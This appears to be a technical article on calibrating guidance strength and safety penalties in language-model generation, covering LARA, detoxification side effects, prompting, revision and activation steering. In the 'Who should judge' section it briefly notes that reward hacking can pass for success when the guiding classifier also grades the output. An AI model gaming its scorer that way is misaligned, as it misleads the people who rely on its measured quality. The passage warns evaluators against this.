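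Suppose β is 1 and the base model is equally likely to write any of three texts, which have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and penalties of 0, 0.2 and 1.

| λ | Plain text | Moderate text | Extreme text | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.58 | 0.71 |
| 2.4 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.23 |

Raising λ moves probability from texts with above-average cost to texts with below-average cost, so the expected cost never rises. It falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost divided by β. At λ = 0 the variance is 0.165, so a small increase in λ lowers the expected cost by about 0.165 per unit of λ.

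Because the cost only falls as λ rises, a binary search finds the right λ quickly. With a limit of 0.30 and a search range from 0 to 6, the first guess is 3, which gives a cost of 0.23 and is stricter than necessary. The next guess is 1.5, halfway between 0 and 3, and its cost of 0.44 is too high. Then 2.25 gives 0.32 and 2.625 gives 0.27, and the search converges on 2.4. Stopping at 3 would also have met the limit, but it would have lowered the expected reward by another 0.12. If the cost is already within the limit at λ = 0, no penalty is needed.

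LARA searches without generating new text at every step. It samples several responses to each calibration prompt from the base model, scores them once and recalculates their probabilities for each λ. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) adjusts the weights of several scorers together to raise a trusted measure of quality on the calibration prompts. That suits a system with many attributes, but it finds the best overall compromise without enforcing a limit on any one attribute.

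Treating λ as a ratio also helps prevent stronger guidance from cancelling the penalty. In the earlier headline example, "shocking" had a probability of 0.20 at a strength of 3 and a penalty weight of 2. Doubling only the strength raised it to 0.48. Doubling both would lower it slightly to 0.19, because at this ratio "shocking" loses slightly more from the penalty than it gains from engagement. At a lower ratio, it could gain more than it lost, and increasing both would then make it more likely. A designer who changes the strength should therefore scale the penalty weight with it and then repeat the search.

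### How LARA performed

Chittepu and colleagues tested LARA on two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, with helpfulness as the reward and harmfulness as the cost. They calibrated λ on 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. To be cautious, they recalculated λ for 10,000 random resamples of the data and used a value near the top of the resulting range. The recalculation took about two minutes.

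The Llama results for best-of-20 show how the price rises as the limit gets stricter. Lower costs are better and can be negative.

| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | limit out of reach |

Best-of-20 met every achievable limit, but tightening the limit from −4.00 to −4.50 multiplied λ by nearly 30. With λ that large, the system chooses almost entirely by harmlessness, and raising λ further cannot yield a response safer than the safest of the 20. A very large λ is therefore a sign that the base model needs a better prompt or some fine-tuning.

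For the main comparison, the researchers set the limit at −4, which gave a λ of 0.6 for Llama, and used 1,024 test prompts. They graded the answers with separate models for helpfulness and harmfulness. Best-of-20 balanced the two better than any other method that left the base model's weights unchanged. Without the penalty, its answers were highly harmful, and at a λ of 2 they were less helpful and only marginally safer than at 0.6. At 0.6, it was more helpful than SafeDPO, a fine-tuning method, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF, which trains the model's weights against the same kind of limit, did best overall.

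The token-level methods ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q did poorly. Their answers were less harmful than the base model's, but also less helpful. CD-Q did best of the three, which Chittepu and colleagues attribute to its being trained to predict the expected final reward of unfinished text. All three used only a guidance strength of 2, so trying other values might have improved their results.

GPT-4o-mini also rated Safe RLHF highest when scoring the same answers from 1 to 10, but it gave best-of-20 almost the same ratings with and without the penalty. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate scoring models. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini was mostly rating overall quality, which would hide any trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. They recommend using separate scoring models instead.

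That explanation is plausible. If a judge's opinion of how lively a headline is influences its rating for clickbait, the judge can't help to set a penalty on clickbait. This possibility also weakens the evidence for SITAlign, which rests on GPT-4's judgements of both goals. But the low correlation doesn't prove that the separate models were right. They come from the group that released Safe RLHF's code, and they may make the same mistakes as the models LARA used. Human ratings of the two properties would be better evidence.

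### What an average limit leaves open

LARA limits only the average cost, so individual texts can be far worse. In the three-text example, λ = 2.4 meets the limit of 0.30, yet the extreme text, with a cost of 1, still appears one time in five. The average is also taken over prompts, so very restrained headlines about budgets could offset lurid ones about murders. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the average can miss rare but severe failures. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) aims for a stricter guarantee, that responses are safe with probability one. For headlines, a simpler safeguard is to combine the calibrated penalty with a hard limit on each finished headline.

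The proof also assumes that the system samples whole texts in exact proportion to base probability × exp((r − λc) / β). Best-of-N approximates this, since it always keeps the highest-scoring text, so Chittepu and colleagues advise using an N at least as large as the number of responses per calibration prompt. With a smaller N, the outputs stay closer to the base model than the calibration assumed, which makes the penalty stricter than necessary.

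Token-level guidance can't follow the exact rule either, because that would require averaging over every possible continuation, so Chittepu and colleagues call λ a heuristic in this setting. The designer can use it as a sensible first guess, then adjust it after measuring the excess in text the guided model has written.

The designer can adjust the weight with the same kind of binary search, generating new texts for each weight. It is best to try a few widely spaced weights first, because excess may not fall steadily as the weight of a token-level penalty rises. The results also vary by chance, so if the aim is to have no more than 10% of headlines judged excessive, a sample of 200 should contain no more than about 13 such headlines before the designer can be reasonably confident. LARA's formula for sampling error is little help in choosing the sample size. With rewards and costs between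 −1 and 1, a search range from 0 to 1, β at 1 and 20 responses per prompt, one of its terms allows an error of more than 300 in the average cost.

### Rechecking on new prompts

Settings chosen on one set of prompts partly fit chance features of that set. To account for this, Gui and colleagues split their data, chose a cap on N using one half, and measured its effect on the other. For the six combinations in which the top-scoring responses were worse than average, the cap raised the share of correct answers by 9 percentage points over best-of-32. Across all 65 combinations, the gain was under 1 point because most needed no cap.

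Khattar and colleagues had less encouraging results. Their system chose actions for a simulated robot, weighting safety and task progress equally. They added errors to the simulator that predicted what each action would do. In one group of tasks, when the system chose among 75 actions with the original weights, it completed the task safely in 70% of attempts and violated safety in 18%. Refitting the weights and making a softer choice among the high-scoring actions changed these figures to 86% and 4%. But on 57 cases not used in the fitting, refitting raised safe completion only from 52.3% to 53.9%. With a different kind of simulator error, refitting made both safety and completion worse.

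They also found that no penalty weight can correct the simulator's mistakes. In one test, the system rejected every action that the simulator predicted to be unsafe, which is equivalent to an unlimited penalty. It still chose unsafe actions that the simulator had wrongly predicted to be safe, and the number of such choices rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. A larger search finds more of the penalty scorer's mistakes. Stronger guidance in the headline system could likewise produce more clickbait headlines that the scorer wrongly rates as within the limit.

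The final check needs new prompts and a judgement of excess that doesn't come from the penalty model. The designer should look at each type of story separately, because the average can be acceptable even when one type fails. If the designer changes the settings after this check, the next check also needs new prompts. Changing the base model, scorer, sampling temperature or number of candidates also requires a new check, because each alters the texts that the penalty model scores.

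## Measuring the result and comparing it with simpler methods

Most evaluations of guidance report how many texts have the wanted attribute. Stronger guidance usually raises that number, so overshooting can't be detected from it. Detection requires a target level for the attribute and a separate judgement of excess, along with checks on fluency, variety and meaning. The same measurements can be used to compare token-level guidance with simpler methods, such as a carefully worded prompt.

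### Distance from a target

Suppose an editor wants headlines at level 5 on a scale of liveliness from 0 to 9, and three systems write two headlines each.

| System | Levels | Average level | Error of the average | Spread | Average error per headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 and 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 and 9 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 8 and 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A classifier that only decides whether a headline is lively would probably rank C first. The average level can't separate A from B, whose headlines are either dull or lurid.

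Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, therefore measured both the error of the average and the spread. They asked language models for ten degrees of anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness. The target for each setting lies on a straight line between the lowest and highest intensity wanted:

target = lowest + (setting / 9) × (highest − lowest)

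They also had GPT-4 judge whether each response still answered the question.

Zhou and colleagues measured intensity by having GPT-4 compare pairs of texts and pick the more intense one. They turned the results into ratings with the Elo system, best known from chess. A lead of 100 points means the higher-rated text should win 64% of comparisons. On the anger scale, "Let's work on this issue together" rated about 860, "I'm quite upset about this" about 1,570 and "I won't tolerate this madness!" about 2,130. If the first and last sentences marked the ends of the range, setting 3 would correspond to a rating of about 1,280. People's choices closely matched the win rates the ratings predicted. To reduce the number of comparisons, they rated 300 texts thoroughly and compared each new text only with those of similar intensity.

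Ratings like these make a better target than a classifier's probability, because a 0.6 probability of anger estimates how likely the text is to be angry rather than how angry it is. Editors could build a similar scale by comparing a few hundred pairs of headlines.

When the right level varies from text to text, the error has to be measured separately for each text. *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding* (Coroi, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, does this for toxicity, where each user has a different tolerance. A headline system could set a higher target for a story about a cup final than for one about a budget.

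### The other four measurements

| Quality | What to measure | What a weaker measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Excess | Share of headlines that editors find too strong for the story | A high attribute score can mean success or exaggeration |
| Fluency | Human ratings, and the share of texts above a perplexity limit | Average perplexity can hide a few broken texts |
| Variety | Repeated phrases within each text and across all texts | Each text can look fine while all of them share a formula |
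| Meaning | Main facts kept, and unsupported facts added | A fluent text can tell a different story |

Repetition can lower a text's perplexity and so make it score better, as happened with Yang and Klein's topic-word bonuses. Suppose the judging model gives every token of a 40-token text a probability of 0.05, so the text's perplexity is 20. If the second half instead repeats one phrase, and the model gives each token there a probability of 0.9, perplexity falls to 4.7. The style-imitation system in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (Tran, Bao and Carpuat, 2026) checks for repetition separately, rejecting any text whose ending repeats the passage just before it.

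Repetition across texts needs a separate check from repetition within a text. Aperstein and colleagues printed five headlines generated without the penalty, and two of them began "What is Behind". Neither contains repetition, so only a comparison across headlines would reveal the shared opening.

A rewriting example in *C3TG* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows why meaning should be measured too. In the original story, a disabled man slowly carries a soiled comforter to the laundry room after his cat has been sick. The system had to make the story more joyful, humorous, casual and knowledgeable. The final version came close to all four targets, but it omits the man's disability and adds a claim that cats recover from nausea in about twenty minutes.

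Copied wording and added length can also distort a comparison. Tran and colleagues found that a simple prompt got high scores for imitating an author because the model reused the author's wording. TinyStyler, a competing trained method, made short texts 2.3 to 4.4 times longer, which gave the style scorers more text to match.

These measurements should cover a grid of guidance strengths and penalty weights. Five strengths, four weights and 100 source stories give 2,000 headlines, and automatic measures can score all of them. People can then rate only the headlines from settings that come near the target level.

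The most useful comparison is between settings that reach the same attribute level. Suppose a strength of 4 without a penalty reaches level 5, and editors find 20% of the headlines excessive. If a strength of 6 with a penalty also reaches level 5 but only 8% are excessive, the penalty is helping. If 20% are still excessive, the designer could get the same result with a strength of 4 and no penalty model.

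A summary score should reveal a serious weakness even when other results are strong. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, use the harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. For scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.63 and the harmonic mean is 0.25.

### Who should judge

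The classifier that guides the model should not also be used to evaluate the result, because reward hacking would then look like success. Coroi used one toxicity classifier, Detoxify, for guidance and another, Google's Perspective API, for evaluation. Li and colleagues don't say whether they used different classifiers to guide their system and to measure its accuracy.

A judge that differs from the guiding classifier can still make the same mistakes. Coroi notes that both toxicity classifiers can give high scores to harmless text about people's identities. Agreement between two language models is also weak evidence of how people would judge the text. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) guided a model to write at three reading levels. GPT-4o recognised the intended level in 84.5% of texts and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 85.2%, but three human judges averaged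 71% on a smaller sample. The human judges' accuracy on the intermediate level ranged from 53% to 76%, so one rater per text is not enough.

Human raters for a headline system should see the article and the headline but not the settings, and answer four questions:

1. Is the headline too flat, about right or too strong for this story?
2. Does it read naturally?
3. Does it leave out the main fact, or claim something the article doesn't support?
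4. Would you publish it?

If raters judged only how engaging a headline is, exaggerated headlines would be rewarded. One group of raters should judge liveliness and another should judge excess, because a rater who judges both can let an overall impression of the headline influence both answers. Chittepu and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o-mini did this.

### Side effects of detoxification

Two studies from 2021 found harm that average scores did not show. One of them, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), found that basic methods lowered automatic toxicity scores but made models worse at handling text about marginalised groups or in their dialects. After strong detoxification, people often disagreed with the automatic scorer when it still rated a text as highly toxic.

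*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found that detoxified models wrote lower-quality continuations when the prompt was in African American English, and that stronger detoxification made the bias worse. The paper attributes this to toxicity data and classifiers that associate toxicity with African American English and mentions of minority identities, so steering a model away from toxicity also steers it away from that dialect and those mentions.

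The same associations still appear in the data used for guidance. An and colleagues published the 50 tokens most strongly linked to toxic text in their data. Besides insults, the list contains "her", "she", "woman", "women" and "black". A system that used these scores to avoid toxicity would make such words less likely in harmless sentences too.

In Coroi's test, scores for attacks on identity fell by 35%, more than for any other kind of toxicity. Because both classifiers can mistake a mention of identity for an attack, it is unclear how much of the drop came from removing attacks. A direct check would be to run the guided and unguided models on harmless text from each group and dialect, then compare the changes in perplexity and in ratings by people who use that dialect.

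### A small recent test of token-level penalties

Coroi's system is a penalty model without an attribute classifier. At each step, Detoxify scores the 20 most likely tokens from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for six kinds of toxicity, and the system subtracts a weighted sum of the scores. The weights differ by user and come from PRISM, a public collection of chatbot responses rated by people from 75 countries. The target for each prompt is the toxicity of the response that the user accepted.

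Coroi compared three versions. The linear version always applies the penalty. The gated version does the same, except that it applies no guidance for users who seem tolerant. The threshold version penalises a candidate only if its toxicity exceeds a threshold, the user's usual level, and the penalty grows with the square of the difference between the logarithms of the two values. With a category weight of 0.03 and the chosen multiplier of 75, the penalty lowers a candidate's log-probability by about 1.1 at twice the threshold and by about 12 at ten times the threshold.

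| | Reduction in average error | Prompts affected | Error no worse than unguided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear penalty | 21.0% | 78% | 68.8% |
| Gated penalty | 19.2% | 70% | 70.7% |
| Threshold penalty | 14.8% | 13% | 88.8% |

The threshold version changed few responses, and unchanged responses count as no worse, which inflates its 88.8% score. It cut the error by 34% on the prompts it affected, but there were only 78. The always-on linear penalty sometimes overshot by reducing toxicity for users who had accepted more toxic responses. A score that rewarded only low toxicity would have counted this as an improvement.

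The linear version used a penalty weight of 30,000, but most of the scores it multiplies are tiny. With a user weight of 0.03, a toxicity score of 0.001 lowers a token's log-probability by only 0.9. A score of 0.1 lowers it by 90, which effectively bans the token if a safer candidate is available.

Responses stayed fluent on average, with perplexity rising from 2.05 to 2.24 under the linear penalty. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66.1% to 65.7%. At weights above 45,000, individual responses could exceed a perplexity of 110 even when the average stayed low. Scoring 20 candidates per step slowed generation from 31 tokens a second to between 13 and 15.

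The evidence for personalisation is weaker. The average error started at only 0.0107 on a scale from 0 to 1 because most of the prompts were harmless. The responses that users accepted and rejected typically differed in toxicity by only 0.0098, so the targets are very noisy. The linear penalty's improvement varied from 7% to 31% across three samples of 200 prompts. The reductions matched each user's own weights only a little better than another user's, with median similarities of 0.845 and 0.765.

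The meaning of the weights is also unclear. Coroi interprets a high weight as sensitivity in the linear version, but a high average weight as tolerance in the gated version. Coroi acknowledges that the average partly reflects how much toxic text a user happened to see. The thesis has no human ratings or comparison with prompting.

### Prompting with calibrated wording

Zhou and colleagues found that a prompt can set the strength of an attribute fairly well if the developer first tests how the model responds to different phrases. For each model and attribute, they tried 20 descriptions of intensity and kept the sequence that best matched the ten targets. They compared this with adjusting the model's internal activations. The table shows their results averaged over the five attributes. Better results have lower error and spread and higher relevance.

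| Model | Error: prompting | Error: activations | Spread: prompting | Spread: activations | Relevance: prompting | Relevance: activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1.65 | 1.66 | 1.79 | 1.42 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.96 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 1.52 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.04 | 1.37 | 1.31 | 1.52 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

Prompting was more accurate with both Llama models and tied with Mistral. Its main weakness was conciseness, where responses to the same instruction varied in length three to five times as much as with activation steering. GPT-4, which Zhou and colleagues could only prompt, had the lowest average error, 0.63.

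Calibrating the phrases cut GPT-4's average error on the four attributes other than conciseness to 0.60, from 1.63 with a fixed list of adverbs from "extremely not" to "extremely". Phrases chosen for other models also worked worse. For the same low level of formality, the best description for GPT-4 was "Highly Inappropriate", while Llama 2 70B needed a neutral one. Llama 2 70B had a larger error than the 7B model on three attributes and a smaller one on two, which doesn't support Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that larger models may be worse at this kind of control.

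Direct comparisons between prompting and token-level guidance have produced conflicting results, partly because the models differ in how well they follow instructions. Shin and colleagues found that a prompt slightly outperformed classifier guidance with Llama 2, while Kim and colleagues found that token-level scores did better on one of two benchmarks. Neither study compared the methods at equal levels of excess.

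### Revising whole drafts

C3TG, the system of Li and colleagues, sets numerical targets and rewrites a draft until classifiers place it near them. It first writes a draft by combining the next-token predictions of several language models, each trained on one attribute. BERT classifiers then score the draft, and a language model turns the scores into instructions such as "slightly raise humor". The system accepts a rewrite only if it lowers this total:

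sum of weight × |score − target| + sum of penalty weight × |score − previous score|

The first sum covers the target attributes and counts overshooting as heavily as undershooting. The second covers attributes that the current rewrite should leave alone, so that adding humour doesn't also change the formality. The penalty weight is larger for attributes that usually change together.

Li and colleagues tested the system on five-sentence stories and on longer fiction. Five people rated the texts from 1 to 5 on how well they matched the requested attributes.

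| Method | Accuracy, short stories | Accuracy, longer fiction | Human rating, short | Human rating, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 32.4% | 29.7% | 3.40 | 3.05 |
| Combined model outputs (Model Arithmetic) | 87.5% | 84.2% | 4.20 | 3.77 |
| Prompting | 89.5% | 80.0% | 4.73 | 3.24 |
| Fine-tuning | 79.0% | 75.0% | 4.33 | 3.65 |
| C3TG | 90.4% | 85.6% | 4.74 | 3.65 |

Human raters saw almost no difference in attribute control between C3TG and prompting on short stories, though they rated C3TG's fluency higher (4.53 compared with 3.97). On longer fiction, C3TG scored clearly higher than prompting but slightly lower than Model Arithmetic. PPLM's low scores are weak evidence about classifier guidance in general, because Li and colleagues had to adapt single-attribute methods to handle several attributes.

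Removing the penalty on unwanted changes lowered accuracy on short stories from 90.4% to 78.5% and raised average toxicity from 0.12 to 0.36. C3TG also handled conflicting requests better than a single prompted rewrite. When the story had to express fear at 0.7 and joy at 1.0, C3TG's average error was 0.08, compared with 0.19 for the prompted rewrite. But the prompt got one attempt, while C3TG could use its scores to try again. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of attempts.

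The amount of computation C3TG needs is hard to estimate. Li and colleagues report that it takes 1.6 times as long as the fastest rival method. They also report an average of nearly three rounds per text and about four attempts per round, or roughly a dozen rewrites per text. A single prompted draft should need far less computation.

### Steering internal activations

Activation steering adds a fixed direction to the model's internal activations instead of scoring candidate tokens. This direction is usually the difference between the model's average activations on texts with the attribute and on texts without it. Adding it takes almost no computation, and its strength can be adjusted continuously by changing its multiplier.

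*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses what happens as this multiplier grows. In its simplified model, steering adds a fixed score, multiplied by the strength, to each token's logit. This is the same as the guidance formula with fixed attribute scores, so the results apply to both. A token's probability rises while its score is above the current average, then falls once the highest-scoring tokens have pulled the average above that score. In the headline example, the probability of "reveals" followed this pattern, rising from 0.30 without guidance to 0.46 at a strength of 1, then falling to 0.21 at 6 as "shocking" took over.

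The researchers also showed that, at small strengths, the loss in prediction quality on ordinary text is proportional to the square of the strength, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the loss. In tests on eleven language models, the loss eventually levelled off because at very high strengths the models' output no longer depended on the prompt. The researchers suggest first finding the strength at which output clearly degenerates, then searching below it for the strongest effect within a fixed loss of quality. To avoid excess, a designer would instead stop at the target level.

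Constant steering works poorly when it has to combine several attributes. Gurgurov and colleagues tested nine instruction-tuned models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on 126 language-behaviour pairs, such as German and humour. The scores combine success on both attributes with relevance.

| Method | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 72.4 |
| Constant steering | 49.6 |
| Steering with gradients from a classifier | 43.2 |
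| Variable strength, each attribute trained separately | 64.8 |
| Variable strength, attributes trained together | 82.5 |

The best method trains small gates that set each direction's strength from the model's current activations, with all the directions active during training. It beat prompting by 10 points, but it needs example responses for each combination of attributes. It also reduced average accuracy on general knowledge tests from 70.7% to 63.9% in two Llama models. Constant steering with two directions reduced it to 41.6%. The classifier method, which is closest to PPLM, scored far below prompting. Every score rises with more of the requested attribute, so the comparison can't show which method adds too much of it.

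### Scores from token counts

SWAI, a method by An and colleagues, needs no trained classifier. It scores each token by comparing how often it appears in texts with and without the attribute, adjusting for the uncertainty of rare tokens. At each step, SWAI takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores. This multiplies their odds against the other 50 by about 4.5.

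| Method | Reading level | Politeness | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1% | 56.7% | 50.3% |
| GeDi | 39.0% | 22.1% | 52.6% |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 68.8% | 76.9% |
| SWAI | 84.5% | 77.2% | 78.3% |

These figures are GPT-4o's judgements of how often Llama 3.1 8B produced the requested class. The model had no instruction tuning, so it was poorly suited to following prompts. When prompted for one of three reading levels, it scored 37.1%, which is close to guessing. An instruction-tuned model would probably do much better. The results for GeDi and DExperts are more informative because neither method needs the base model to follow instructions, though both might improve at other guidance strengths.

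Accuracy depends on both the choice of tokens and the strength of the bonus. When An and colleagues shuffled the scores among tokens, accuracy on reading level fell by 28 to 46 percentage points. Raising the bonus from 1.0 to 1.5 increased accuracy from 64.7% to 84.5%, but accuracy fell at 2.0 and 2.5.

The method cannot protect meaning because it gives a token the same score in every context. In one elementary-level example about saving the Amazon, the model wrote that rainforests do not exist only in Africa, then added "There are other rainforests in other parts of Africa." The vocabulary is simple, as requested, but the passage makes no sense. SWAI is best suited to attributes that show in individual words, so it would work poorly for clickbait, for the same reason that the keyword lists of Gu and colleagues do.

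### Conditions that favour each method

| Method | Access needed | Extra computation | Control over strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Text only | Almost none after calibration | In steps |
| Choosing among finished drafts | Text only | One full generation per draft | Number of drafts or a softer choice |
| Revising drafts | Text only, if a prompt writes the first draft | Several full rewrites | Numerical targets |
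| Activation steering | Internal activations | Very little | Continuous |
| Token counts | Logits | Very little | Continuous |
| Token-level classifier | Logits | Half the speed in Coroi's test, less with a larger base model | Continuous |

Prompting, selection and revision are the practical choices when a company sells access to a model without revealing its logits. A continuous setting matters most when users control the strength themselves, for example with a slider. If a newspaper needs only three levels of liveliness, three tested prompts may be enough. Activation steering suits an operator who runs the model and handles many requests, because it adds little computation to each one.

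How well selection compares with guidance depends on the length of the text. Twenty drafts of a 12-token headline total only 240 tokens, and the judge can read each headline in full alongside its article. Selection alone is less reliable for long texts. If each paragraph independently has an even chance of being acceptable, a five-paragraph article has one chance in 32, and 20 complete drafts give only a 47% chance that at least one is acceptable throughout. Selecting one paragraph at a time wastes far less text. Token-level guidance can also correct a long text as it develops, but small distortions can accumulate more than they would in a short one.
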